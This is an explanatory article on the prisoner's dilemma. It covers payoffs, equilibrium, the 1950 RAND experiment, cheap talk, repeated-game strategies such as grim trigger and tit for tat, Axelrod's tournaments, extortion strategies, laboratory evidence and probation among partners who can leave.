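# The prisoner's dilemma and cooperation among self-interested agents: how stable links form, hold and break

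## What is the prisoner's dilemma, and what is a link between self-interested agents?

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had done so. It belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide. The name comes from a story in which police hold two accomplices in separate cells and a prosecutor offers each the same deal. If only one testifies against the other, the one who testifies goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both testify, both get a middling sentence. If neither does, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor charge. Each prisoner does better by testifying, whatever the other does, so both testify and serve longer than if they had kept quiet.

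The prisoner's dilemma can arise in ordinary trades that have nothing to do with crime. In a version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and both would rather have two caps than one. Each must decide alone whether to hand over a cap. Each does better by keeping it whatever the other does, yet both prefer a swap to no swap. The same dilemma arises in any trade where neither side can make its own delivery depend on the other's.

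### The payoff table

The usual numbers for the game are these, with the row player's payoff first in each cell:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player defects by making the move that serves them at their partner's expense. The payoffs are T (temptation, 5) for defecting on a cooperator, R (reward, 3) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment, 1) for mutual defection, and S (the sucker's payoff, 0) for cooperating with a defector. A game with this structure is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S.

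If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is better for Row in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperation. Row can work this out without predicting Column's choice or knowing Column's payoffs. Column can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both cooperated.

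Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. If one player switches to cooperation while the other keeps defecting, its payoff drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting while the other cooperates.

The more likely Row thinks Column is to cooperate, the more Row expects to gain by defecting. Suppose Row believes Column will cooperate with probability q. Row then expects 3q points from cooperating and 5q + (1 − q), or 4q + 1, from defecting. The expected gain from defecting is therefore q + 1 points, which rises from 1 when Row is certain Column will defect to 2 when Row is certain Column will cooperate.

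Most work on repeated play also requires that 2R > T + S, so that two players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily. The payoffs here meet this condition, since 6 > 5. Taking turns gives each player an average of 2.5 a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

The donation game is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player can give the partner a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself. Then T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c, and both conditions hold for any b > c > 0. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1. Defecting always saves a player exactly c, whatever the partner does. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 table the saving depends on the partner's move, so that prisoner's dilemma is not a donation game. The cap exchange is a donation game because the giver loses the value of one cap and the receiver gains something worth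 more.

A well-known objection to the dominance argument is that it treats the partner's move as fixed. Some philosophers think this is a mistake when the two players reason alike, especially when one is an exact replica of the other. If the partner makes the same move as the player with probability r, a cooperator can expect 3r points and a defector 5(1 − r) + r, so cooperating has the higher expected payoff when r exceeds 5/7, about 71 percent. The reply is that neither choice causes the other, so defecting still adds one or two points whatever the replica does. This reply is the standard view in game theory, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that both views still have committed defenders.

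### Self-interest is not malice

The payoffs stand for whatever a player cares about, which need not be money or comfort. Suppose each player values a point for the partner at one fifth of a point of its own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 3.6 to each player and mutual defection 1.2. Defecting on a cooperator still brings 5, and cooperating with a defector brings 1, a fifth of the partner's 5. The order of the payoffs stays the same, so two mildly kind players face the same dilemma. Cooperation becomes the best move whatever the partner does only when the weight on the partner's points exceeds two thirds.

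Spite creates a different game. A player who counts every point for the partner as a point lost values mutual cooperation and mutual defection equally, at 0, so two such players gain nothing by cooperating with each other.

Unselfishness does not guarantee harmony either. Two selfless charities, one for clean water and one for schools, may still waste money competing for the same donors. Some conflict usually remains even after each side has counted everything it cares about, including other people's welfare, and the dilemma concerns that remaining conflict. Thomas Schelling's 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict* turned economists' attention away from games such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss. According to the Nobel Prize (2018) account of his work, Schelling stressed that nearly all decisions involving several people mix common and conflicting interests. Game theorists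 call these mixed-motive games, and the prisoner's dilemma is the harshest of the simple ones.

### The experiment of 1950

The game began as a test of Nash's theory. In January 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute, wanted to know whether real people would end up at the equilibrium. They chose a hard case, a game in which equilibrium play earned much less than cooperation. Two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, played it 100 times in a row, communicating only their moves.

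The payoffs were in pennies and favoured one side. According to *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993), constant defection would have earned the two players nothing and 50 cents respectively, and constant cooperation 50 cents and a dollar. They actually earned 40 and 65 cents, far from the equilibrium and well short of full cooperation. In an anecdote from the economist Barkley Rosser, reprinted by Econlib (2013), the mathematician tried cooperation first, Alchian was slow to reciprocate, and the arrangement collapsed just before the end. The story is second-hand and was told some sixty years later, but it fits the totals.

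Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence against the equilibrium theory. *Some Experimental Games* (Flood, 1958) proposed supplementing the theory with a "split-the-difference principle". Nash, who had seen a draft, disagreed. He wrote that a hundred rounds between the same two people are one long game, in which each can respond to what the other has done. Constant defection is the only exact equilibrium of that long game, but cooperating until the other defects comes very close to being one, and becomes one if nobody knows when the game will stop. He suggested that the experimenters should have tested the single-round prediction by rotating the partners and keeping their choices secret until the end. He also remarked that "one would have thought them more rational", given how much money the pair had failed to win.

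Nash had the stronger argument in this exchange, at least about a single round. We can learn very little about how people play a single round from one pair of players who expected to play a hundred.

Albert Tucker, Nash's doctoral supervisor, added the story about prisoners a few months later, when he had to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. He wrote it for a handout, which Rasmusen (2005) lists as "A Two-Person Dilemma" and dates to May 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the name "prisoner's dilemma" first appeared in print in a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, though Tucker often gets credit for it.

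### Coordination, trust and the dilemma

Not every failure to cooperate is a prisoner's dilemma, and the remedy depends on which game the players are in.

Sometimes self-interested agents want the same thing and only have to agree on how to get it. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) describe two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, who want to eat together and have three equally good restaurants to choose from. Each gets 3 if they meet and 0 if they pick different restaurants. Susan says where she is going, Roberto believes her because she has no reason to lie, and they meet there.

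The stag hunt, a story that goes back to Rousseau, is harder. Hunters can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, and any of them may be tempted to run after a passing hare. In *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001), hunting stag together is worth 4 to each hunter, hunting hare is worth 3 whatever the other does, and hunting stag alone is worth 0. It is a Nash equilibrium for both to hunt stag, and another for both to hunt hare. A hunter who thinks the partner will hunt stag with probability q expects 4q from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, so he should hunt stag only if q is above three quarters. A hunter who thinks the partner is equally likely to do either will therefore hunt hare, and may be sensible to do so. Trust is all the hunters lack, because once each is confident that the other will hunt stag, neither has any reason to leave.

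Lowering only the temptation payoff, from 5 to 2, turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which cooperating is the better move for anyone who thinks the partner is more likely than not to cooperate. When the payoff is 5, even a player who is certain the partner will cooperate earns 2 more by defecting.

Some theorists, including Ken Binmore and Robert Sugden, argue that the prisoner's dilemma is a poor model of the problem of cooperation, because the problem has no solution if cooperating is never an equilibrium. They are right about the single round, so anything that gets self-interested agents to cooperate has to change the game. Skyrms points out that one way to do this is to make it likely that the agents will meet again.

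### Why a promise changes nothing

Suppose the two players may talk before a single round, and Row says, "I will cooperate." Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to such a message. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants it believed only when it is true, and self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it.

Row's promise fails both. Column's cooperation raises Row's payoff from 0 to 3 if Row means to cooperate, and from 1 to 5 if Row means to defect. Row would therefore make the same promise whether honest or lying, so Column learns nothing from it. If Column did believe the promise and cooperated, Row would get 3 by keeping it and 5 by breaking it. Even a Column who fully trusts the promise does better by defecting.

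Game theorists disagreed about whether talking helps players cooperate in the stag hunt. Robert Aumann pointed to a version in which a hare hunter also gains if the other player hunts the stag, because that leaves more hares. Everyone would then announce "stag" whatever they planned to do, so Aumann concluded that the announcement was worthless. Farrell and Rabin saw the logic but suspected that talk would work anyway.

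Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this with 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all students. They played ten rounds for small sums, with a new random match each time, and in the main sessions one player in each pair could first send a written statement of intent. In Aumann's version of the stag hunt, after a message announcing the cooperative move, senders and receivers both made that move 94 percent of the time. Without messages, the figure was between 29 and 40 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, senders announced cooperation in 71 of 90 cases, but both players then defected in 59 of those 71 and both cooperated in just one.

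Behaviour in the stag hunt came closer to Aumann's prediction when senders had to fix their own move before writing the message. Still, the contrast between the two games is very clear, and it matches what we would expect from their payoffs. The players, though, were strangers ticking a form, not people talking face to face. Farrell and Rabin cite studies in which people playing a prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes act as if mutual cooperation had a value of its own. If we count that value, their game is closer to a stag hunt, even though the money payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma.

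### Agreements and links

A self-enforcing agreement is one that each side keeps because doing so is in its own interest, without an outside enforcer. An agreement to meet at a restaurant is an example. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only self-enforcing agreement is to defect, which both players would do without an agreement. In a binding agreement, something outside the parties' goodwill, such as a court, prevents a breach or makes it unprofitable. If a court took more than 2 points from anyone who defected, cooperation would become the best move in the table whatever the partner did.

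Game theorists call a game non-cooperative when the players cannot make binding agreements. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, went further and assumed that each participant acts without collaborating or communicating with the others. The label describes only the rules, so players may well cooperate if it is in their interest.

Most of the cooperation that matters to people takes place over more than one round. In the eighteenth century, David Hume imagined two neighbours whose corn ripens a day apart. Each could use the other's help with the harvest, and neither cares about the other. They could take turns helping, but the farmer who gets help first would then, using the payoffs in the table, get 3 for returning it and 5 for staying at home. The neighbour foresees that the help won't be returned, compares 0 for helping with 1 for not helping, and stays at home as well, so both lose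 their harvests.

If the two farmers helped each other year after year, they would have a link, which is a continuing relation between two agents in which each gives something up to benefit the other and which either can end. Neighbours can form a link without discussing it. If they agree to help each other and settle terms, such as how many days each owes and who goes first, they have a negotiated link. Links also make possible a worse kind of defection called betrayal, which is defection against a partner who relies on an agreement or on a record of cooperation. A farmer who stays at home after promising to come, or after ten years of coming, has committed betrayal, while one who has never helped anyone and stays at home again has only defected.

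The freedom to leave also matters because it gives each side an outside option, which is what an agent gets if it leaves a link or refuses a deal. Suppose a farmer who hires a labourer instead of dealing with the neighbour ends up with 2. Dealing with the neighbour brings at least 3 if the neighbour cooperates and at most 1 otherwise, so it is worthwhile only if the neighbour will cooperate. Being able to hire a labourer protects both farmers from ending up with 1 or less, but it does not get them to cooperate. With only one harvest ahead, each expects the other to defect, so both hire labourers and finish with 2 when they could have had 3.

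## When does the prospect of future dealings keep two agents cooperating?

The two farmers had no reason to help each other when only one harvest lay ahead. If they will probably face another harvest next year, a farmer who stays at home now has more to lose, because the neighbour can respond by staying at home next time. Two self-interested players can keep cooperating when each would lose more in later rounds by defecting than it would gain today.

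Later rounds count for more when the continuation probability, δ (delta), is higher. This is the chance of another round after the present one or, equally, the weight a player gives to the next round's payoff. With δ = 3/4, the players can expect 1/(1 − δ) = 4 rounds in all, so 3 points a round are worth 12 points in total.

### Grim trigger

Suppose Column plays grim trigger, which means cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever. If Row always cooperates, it gets R in every round, worth R/(1 − δ). If Row defects now, it gets T once. After that Column always defects, so Row can do no better than P in every later round. Defecting is therefore worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

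R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 1/2. At δ = 1/4, cooperation is worth 4 points and defection about 5.3. At δ = 1/2, both are worth 6. At δ = 3/4, cooperation is worth 12 and defection 8.

Column's threat is credible because, once someone has defected, each player expects the other to defect forever, and neither can gain by cooperating alone. Game theorists call a set of strategies subgame perfect when no player would want to abandon its strategy, whatever has happened in the game so far. Two players using grim trigger meet this condition whenever δ is at least 1/2, so their agreement to cooperate and to punish defection is self-enforcing.

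### Why tit for tat needs more patience

Tit for tat is a milder strategy. A player using it cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the partner did in the round before. Someone who defects forever against tit for tat gets T once and P from then on, exactly as against grim trigger. But against tit for tat there is also a cheaper way to cheat, which is to defect once and then make peace. Row gets T now and S in the next round, when it cooperates and Column retaliates, and after that both are cooperating again. Two rounds of cooperation would have brought R and R. The trick fails to pay when

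T + δS ≤ R + δR, or δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S),

which is 2/3 with these payoffs.

At δ = 0.6, for example, steady cooperation is worth 7.5 points and permanent defection 6.5, so grim trigger would keep Row cooperating. But against tit for tat, Row could defect in every other round and collect alternating payoffs of 5 and 0, which are worth about 7.8. A defector loses 2 points in every later round under grim trigger, but only 3 points in a single round under tit for tat if it then returns to cooperating.

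The requirement that 2R > T + S keeps the tit-for-tat threshold below 1. In the donation game, both thresholds equal c/b, which is 1/3 when b = 3 and c = 1.

Tit for tat also has a credibility problem. If Row defects once and both players then follow tit for tat, they will take turns defecting. When δ is above 2/3, Column would do better to overlook the defection and go back to 3 points a round. Tit for tat is therefore not subgame perfect, as Dal Bó and Fréchette note in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016), a survey of theory and experiments.

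### The folk theorem

Patient players can sustain many outcomes besides steady cooperation. By the folk theorem, if δ is high enough, they can sustain in equilibrium any pair of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than it could secure alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure P by defecting.

Some of these equilibria are very unequal. Suppose Column always cooperates and Row defects in three rounds out of every five. Row averages 4.2 points a round and Column 1.2. If each will defect forever once the other departs from the pattern, and both are patient enough, Column will accept this because 1.2 is more than the 1 point a round it would get from mutual defection.

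Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, however high δ is, just as mutual defection is in a single round. Dal Bó and Fréchette quote the economist Jean Tirole, who called this multiplicity of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches". We can therefore tell from the theory when cooperation is possible, but not whether it will happen.

The difficulty is easier to see if each player has only two strategies to choose from, grim trigger and constant defection. With δ = 3/4, Row's expected totals are:

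| | Column plays grim trigger | Column always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays grim trigger** | 12 | 3 |
| **Row always defects** | 8 | 4 |

This is a stag hunt, in which Row should play grim trigger if it thinks Column will do so with probability above 1/5. The required probability is 1/2 at δ = 0.6 and about 6 percent at δ = 0.9, so players who expect to deal with each other for longer need less trust to begin cooperating.

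### What a known last round does

So far neither player has known which round will be the last. Suppose instead that both know there will be exactly ten. Round ten is then like a single game, and both defect. In round nine they know that both will defect in round ten whatever happens now, so they have no reason to cooperate and defect in round nine as well. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on back to round one. This reasoning is called backward induction. Players who follow it end up with 10 points each, when steady cooperation would have brought them 30 each.

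Real players often cooperate anyway, as Alchian and Williams did for much of their hundred rounds. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982) that a little doubt about the partner is enough to make cooperation rational. Suppose Column thinks that, with probability q, Row can only play tit for tat, and that otherwise Row is rational and self-interested.

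If both players have cooperated until the last two rounds, a rational Row will defect in both, because Column will defect in the final round whatever Row does. Let q be the probability that Row plays tit-for-tat instead. If Column defects in both rounds, it can expect 2 + 4q points. If it cooperates in the first and defects in the second, it can expect 1 + 7q, because it would earn 3 and then 5 against tit-for-tat. Column should therefore cooperate in the first of these rounds if q is above 1/3.

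A rational Row now has a reason to pretend. If three rounds are left and Column will cooperate until the last round as long as Row does, Row gets 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 by defecting at once and 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 by cooperating once more and then defecting.

In a longer game a much smaller q is enough. Column can always cooperate until Row defects. Compared with mutual defection, Column then loses at most 1 point if Row turns out to be rational, and gains 2 points a round if Row is playing tit for tat. With n rounds left, Column can therefore expect to gain at least 2qn − 1 points. A rational Row can share in these gains by imitating tit for tat, but loses them all if it reveals itself by defecting first. If q is 1/10, the bound that Kreps and colleagues derived implies that a rational Row will certainly imitate tit for tat while more than 62 rounds remain. The bound does not depend on the length of the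 game, so in a game of a thousand rounds the imitation lasts for more than nine hundred. They add that the bound is loose, so cooperation may last longer.

Even if Column knows that Row is rational, Row will keep up the pretence as long as Row isn't sure that Column knows. Column will act as if deceived, since both gain from it. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation also becomes possible after a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds. Common knowledge means that both players know the number, both know that the other knows it, and so on.

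Only some kinds of doubt about the other player support cooperation. Suppose Column suspects that Row might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator, while both know that Column has no such preference. Kreps and colleagues show that both then defect throughout. If each suspects this of the other, cooperation until near the end is possible but not guaranteed. The case for cooperation is therefore strongest when one player might really be playing tit for tat, as a person plausibly might. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model in the laboratory and judged it a good predictor of their subjects' behavior.

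### Axelrod's tournaments

With so many equilibria, a player needs some other way to choose a strategy. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, tried to find a good one by experiment. For *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980), he invited specialists in game theory to send him computer programs to play the repeated game. He received fourteen, added one that moved at random, and had every program play every other for 200 rounds. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto won with tit for tat, the simplest entry.

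Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament, described in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). He received 62 entries from six countries, mostly from computer hobbyists, and all the entrants could study the earlier results. To avoid a known last round, he had each round lead to another with probability 0.99654, which gives a game an even chance of lasting more than 200 rounds. Rapoport submitted tit for tat again, and it won again.

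Axelrod's explanation was that a player using tit for tat is never the first to defect, retaliates at once, and forgives as soon as the partner cooperates. The rule is also simple enough for the partner to recognise. A tit-for-tat player can't outscore its partner in any match, because it never defects more often than the partner. Against constant defection, it gets 199 points over 200 rounds and the defector gets 204. But two tit-for-tat players get 600 each, while two constant defectors get 200 each. If half of all partners play tit for tat and half always defect, a tit-for-tat player averages about 400 points a match and a defector about 202.

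Tit for tat can do well even when it is rare. With matches of this length, its users outscore constant defectors if more than about one in 400 of the partners they meet also plays tit for tat. Axelrod concluded that a small cluster of reciprocators could establish itself among defectors, although a single reciprocator could not.

The main criticism of the tournaments is that the result depended on who entered. Axelrod himself found that tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had submitted it. Someone submitted it to the second tournament, where it did much worse because several of the new programs exploited its patience.

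Axelrod also ran a simulation in which the more successful programs became more common over time, and cooperative ones took over. *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Nachbar, 1989) traced this success to the limited set of strategies available. With only those strategies, cooperation was an equilibrium and constant defection wasn't. The reverse is true in the full game with a known last round. When Nachbar ran simulations that kept the full game's equilibrium, cooperation could flourish for long periods, but exploiters eventually wiped it out.

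Entrants can also work together. In a twentieth-anniversary tournament, a team from the University of Southampton entered 60 programs that recognised one another by their opening moves. Some then cooperated while their teammates defected, which lowered their own scores and raised their teammates', and the team took the first three places.

Researchers later reran the second tournament, adding every other strategy they could obtain. Their blog post *A new preprint* (2025) reports that tit for tat did not win and that the best original entry came sixteenth. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, produced nearly all of the top fifteen. Axelrod's tournaments are good evidence that reciprocity can succeed against a varied field, but they don't show that tit for tat is the best strategy in general.

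### Mistakes and forgiveness

Tit for tat also works badly when players make mistakes. Suppose Row means to cooperate in round 2 but defects by accident. The table gives Row's move first and Column's second, with C for cooperation and D for defection.

| Strategy of both players | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | CC | DC | DD | DD | DD | DD |
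| Tit for tat | CC | DC | CD | DC | CD | DC |
| Generous tit for tat | CC | DC | CD | CC | CC | CC |
| Win-stay lose-shift | CC | DC | DD | CC | CC | CC |

After one mistaken defection, two players using grim trigger never return to cooperation, while two using tit for tat take turns defecting and average 2.5 points a round. A second mistake may restore cooperation between the tit for tat players, but it is just as likely to leave them both defecting. In the long run, even if mistakes are very rare, they spend half their rounds taking turns defecting, a quarter cooperating and a quarter both defecting. Each averages 2.25 points a round, the same as if both had chosen every move by tossing a coin.

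A player using generous tit for tat always cooperates after the partner has cooperated, and sometimes does so after the partner has defected. In the table Row forgives Column's retaliation in round 4, which ends the feud. Too much forgiveness would invite exploitation. If a player forgives with probability f, a patient partner who defects once and then cooperates again gains 2 points now and can expect to lose 3(1 − f) in the next round. The partner therefore gains nothing overall by defecting as long as f is at most 1/3. At that limit, a mistake leads on average to two retaliations before cooperation resumes. In the donation game the corresponding limit is 1 − c/b, or 2/3 when b = 3 and c = 1, so players can safely forgive more often when the helper gives up little relative to what the recipient gains.

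Under win-stay lose-shift, a player repeats its last move after getting 5 or 3 and switches after getting 1 or 0. When Row defects by mistake in round 2, it gets 5 and defects again in round 3, while Column gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperation in round 4.

Win-stay lose-shift recovers quickly, but a constant defector can exploit it. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the defector gets 5 and 1 in alternate rounds, an average of 3, while the player using win-stay lose-shift averages only 0.5. Constant defection then earns as much as steady cooperation in the long run, and is slightly better for anyone who values early rounds more. In the donation game, however, *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) finds that win-stay lose-shift is a strict equilibrium when b is more than twice c, meaning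 that a player who switches to any of the other strategies compared does worse.

### Extortion

The strategies so far all aim at equal payoffs. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, surprised game theorists by finding strategies that let one player claim an unfair share of the gains. That player follows a fixed rule, and a partner who adjusts its play to get more points will eventually accept the smaller share.

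The rule needs to take account of only the previous round. It consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome. For certain choices of these probabilities, whatever Column does, the long-run averages satisfy

Row's average − P = χ × (Column's average − P).

The extortion factor χ (chi) is the number of points above the mutual defection payoff that Row gets for each such point Column gets. When χ is 1, as with tit for tat, the split is fair.

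When χ = 3, one rule that works with our payoffs is for Row to cooperate with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after cooperating while Column defected, and 7/26 after defecting while Column cooperated. Row never cooperates after mutual defection. If Column always cooperates, Row defects in 4 rounds out of 11 on average, so Row gets 3.73 points a round and Column gets 1.91. If Column always defects, both get 1. Column loses 0.91 points a round by always defecting, so a player interested only in its own score will cooperate despite the unequal split.

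Column may be able to leave for a better partner. If it can't, the success of extortion depends on whether Row is also willing to lose by holding out. A Column that will accept nothing less than equal shares can make the same threat against Row.

Extortioners do badly in evolving populations, where successful strategies become more common, because they increasingly meet one another. Two extortioners with any χ above 1 end up in mutual defection and get 1 point each a round. An extortioner using the rule above beats win-stay lose-shift in every long match, averaging 2.36 points a round to its partner's 1.45, but two players using win-stay lose-shift get 3 each. A player therefore does better with win-stay lose-shift against either kind of partner, getting 3 instead of 2.36 against win-stay lose-shift and 1.45 instead of 1 against an extortioner.

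Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, tested a related strategy from Press and Dyson's family that holds any partner to 2 points a round. In direct matches, it scored about 2.45 points a round against 2 for win-stay lose-shift. In the mathematical model, win-stay lose-shift still drove the strategy out from every starting share tried, from 10 to 90 percent, and simulations with 1,024 agents gave much the same result.

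Extortion can nevertheless help cooperation get started. Hilbe and colleagues found that extortioners can replace constant defectors by chance, since the two do equally well against each other, and then give way to players using win-stay lose-shift. Extortion lasted only in very small populations (about ten players or fewer with the payoffs they used) or where two separate populations played each other, so that extortioners never met other extortioners. When the researchers let one population evolve much more slowly than the other, the slower one came to extort and took more than 90 percent of the gains.

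In large populations, generous strategies do better than extortionate ones. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) describes strategies whose players, unlike extortioners, take the larger share of the loss when the pair falls short of full cooperation. These strategies resisted replacement in all but the smallest populations and could replace any non-cooperative strategy in Press and Dyson's family.

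People facing a single extortioner are in a different position from an evolving population. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports an experiment that paired people with computer players. When the games were long enough and people knew their partner was a computer, extortion earned more than generosity, and over half of the extortionate programs earned more than mutual cooperation would have paid. The people had no other partner available, and perhaps saw little point in punishing a machine.

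### How people play

Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, which pools 15 studies with 2,415 participants and more than 157,000 choices, is the best evidence on how people respond to the prospect of further rounds. Participants kept the same partner throughout a repeated game and could see that partner's moves. In most of the games, a random draw after each round decided whether to continue. When a game ended, participants went on to play more games, usually with new partners.

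The equation that Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted to these data gives the following estimates, for our payoffs, of the percentage of people who cooperate in the opening round:

| Continuation probability | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | 20 | 10 |
| 1/2 | 51 | 43 | 43 |
| 3/4 | 56 | 56 | 64 |
| 0.9 | 58 | 63 | 75 |

At first, the chance of another round makes little difference to whether people cooperate. With experience, they learn to defect when there will be no second round and to cooperate when there will probably be many. This explains why experiments in the 1970s and 1980s, in which people played only one repeated game under each set of conditions, found that the chance of future rounds had a weaker effect.

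In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó found that people cooperated more in games that ended at random than in games of a known length, although both kinds lasted equally long on average. Later studies comparing the two have had mixed results, but cooperation typically collapses near a known end.

The grim-trigger condition helps predict when people will cooperate, but many defect even when it is met. By the seventh game, 49 percent of people opened with cooperation in experiments where cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14 percent where it could not.

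The missing factor is largely the risk of being exploited. The sucker's payoff S does not appear in the grim-trigger condition, because the condition assumes that the partner will cooperate, which people can't be sure of. In one experiment with δ = 3/4, the payoffs were equivalent to T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = −15. Cooperation was an equilibrium, since δ was above 1/2, yet very few people cooperated. Where the temptation and the risk were both small and δ was 7/8, 86 percent cooperated.

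A better test is whether a player should use grim trigger when the partner is equally likely to use grim trigger or always defect. With our payoffs, the player should do so if δ is at least 0.6. Across the experiments, by the seventh game, 56 percent of people cooperated in the first round where this stricter condition held, and 16 percent did where it did not. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high rates of cooperation only where cooperating was worthwhile even for someone with little confidence in the partner.

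That confidence depends partly on luck. People were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round if their previous partner had done so, even though they were usually meeting someone new. They were also about 6 points more likely to after a 15-round game than after a 5-round game. Two groups playing under the same rules can therefore end up cooperating at different rates if their early experiences differ.

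Most people seem to use very simple strategies. Constant defection, grim trigger and tit for tat together accounted for most players in 15 of the 17 sets of conditions that Dal Bó and Fréchette examined. In one experiment, with payoffs equivalent to 5, 3, 1 and −1 and δ = 3/4, an estimated 40 percent of people played tit for tat, 30 percent always defected, 21 percent played grim trigger and 9 percent played suspicious tit for tat, which opens with defection. Hardly anyone cooperated unconditionally. Win-stay lose-shift was also rare everywhere, but its main advantage is quick recovery from mistakes, which people had little need for because they could see each other's moves perfectly.

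## What keeps partners loyal when either can leave?

Grim trigger and tit for tat work only if a cheater has to face the same partner in the next round. Suppose Row can drop Column after any round and find someone else at once, and that the new partner knows nothing about Row and begins by cooperating. With δ = 3/4, staying loyal to one partner earns Row 12 points, while cheating a new partner every round earns 5/(1 − δ) = 20. Column's threat to end the link doesn't deter Row, who was going to leave anyway. If everyone reasons like this, cooperating with a stranger is foolish, so both players in every new pair defect and get 1 point each per round.

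*Cooperation in Anonymous Dynamic Social Networks* (Immorlica, Lucier and Rogers, 2011) points out that in online communities, someone with a bad record can come back under a new name. If nobody can trace a cheat, the worst a victim can do is end the relationship, which deters cheating only if the cheat would lose something they can't quickly replace. The paper traces this idea to labour economics. When there is unemployment, the threat of dismissal makes employees work hard because a dismissed worker can't immediately find another job.

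### Probation

New partners can create this kind of loss by treating each other badly at first. Suppose every new pair defects for N rounds and then cooperates, and the two separate if either breaks the pattern. A player who cheats an established partner gains T − R today. It then has to go through probation with somebody else, which costs R − P in each of the next N rounds. Loyalty pays if

(R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δ^N) ≥ T − R, or δ(1 − δ^N)/(1 − δ) ≥ (T − R)/(R − P).

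With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the right-hand side of the second condition is 1, and the lowest δ that meets it is:

| Rounds of probation (N) | δ needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | No δ below 1 is enough |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.51 |
| Without limit | 0.50 |

One round of probation is never enough. The cheat gets 5 and then 1, while a loyal player gets 3 and then 3, so their totals are the same but the cheat gets most of the points sooner. With two rounds, the cheat gets 5, 1 and 1 against the loyal player's 3, 3 and 3. As probation gets longer, the threshold falls towards 1/2, the same as for grim trigger, because the cheat can then expect almost nothing but mutual defection.

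Probation lowers the payoffs of honest people too. At δ = 3/4, each partner in a new pair facing two rounds of probation can expect 8.5 points, compared with 12 if they could cooperate at once. A community therefore does best with the shortest probation that deters cheating.

Some links end even though both partners are loyal, for instance because one moves away, and the other has to start again with someone new. If this happens with probability x in each round, loyal players have less to lose by cheating, and δ in the condition becomes δ(1 − x). When one link in five ends this way each round, a two-round probation works only if δ is at least 0.77. When more than half of links end this way each round, no probation is long enough to work.

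### Why newcomers don't skip it

Two newcomers would both gain by skipping probation if everyone else kept to it. By cooperating from the first round, they could expect 12 points each. Neither would want to cheat later, since any new partner would insist on probation. But every other new pair could make the same exception. If they all did, a cheat could again move straight to a trusting partner, so probation would no longer deter cheating.

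Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2009), in *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, answered this with an evolutionary argument. When nearly everyone follows the custom of probation, a newcomer who skips it will almost always meet a partner who follows it, and will get 0 instead of 1 by cooperating in the first round. They also found that, for some payoffs, a population can contain both people who cooperate at once and people who start warily. The risk of meeting a wary partner then makes starting again less rewarding, and the population can do better than one in which everybody waits.

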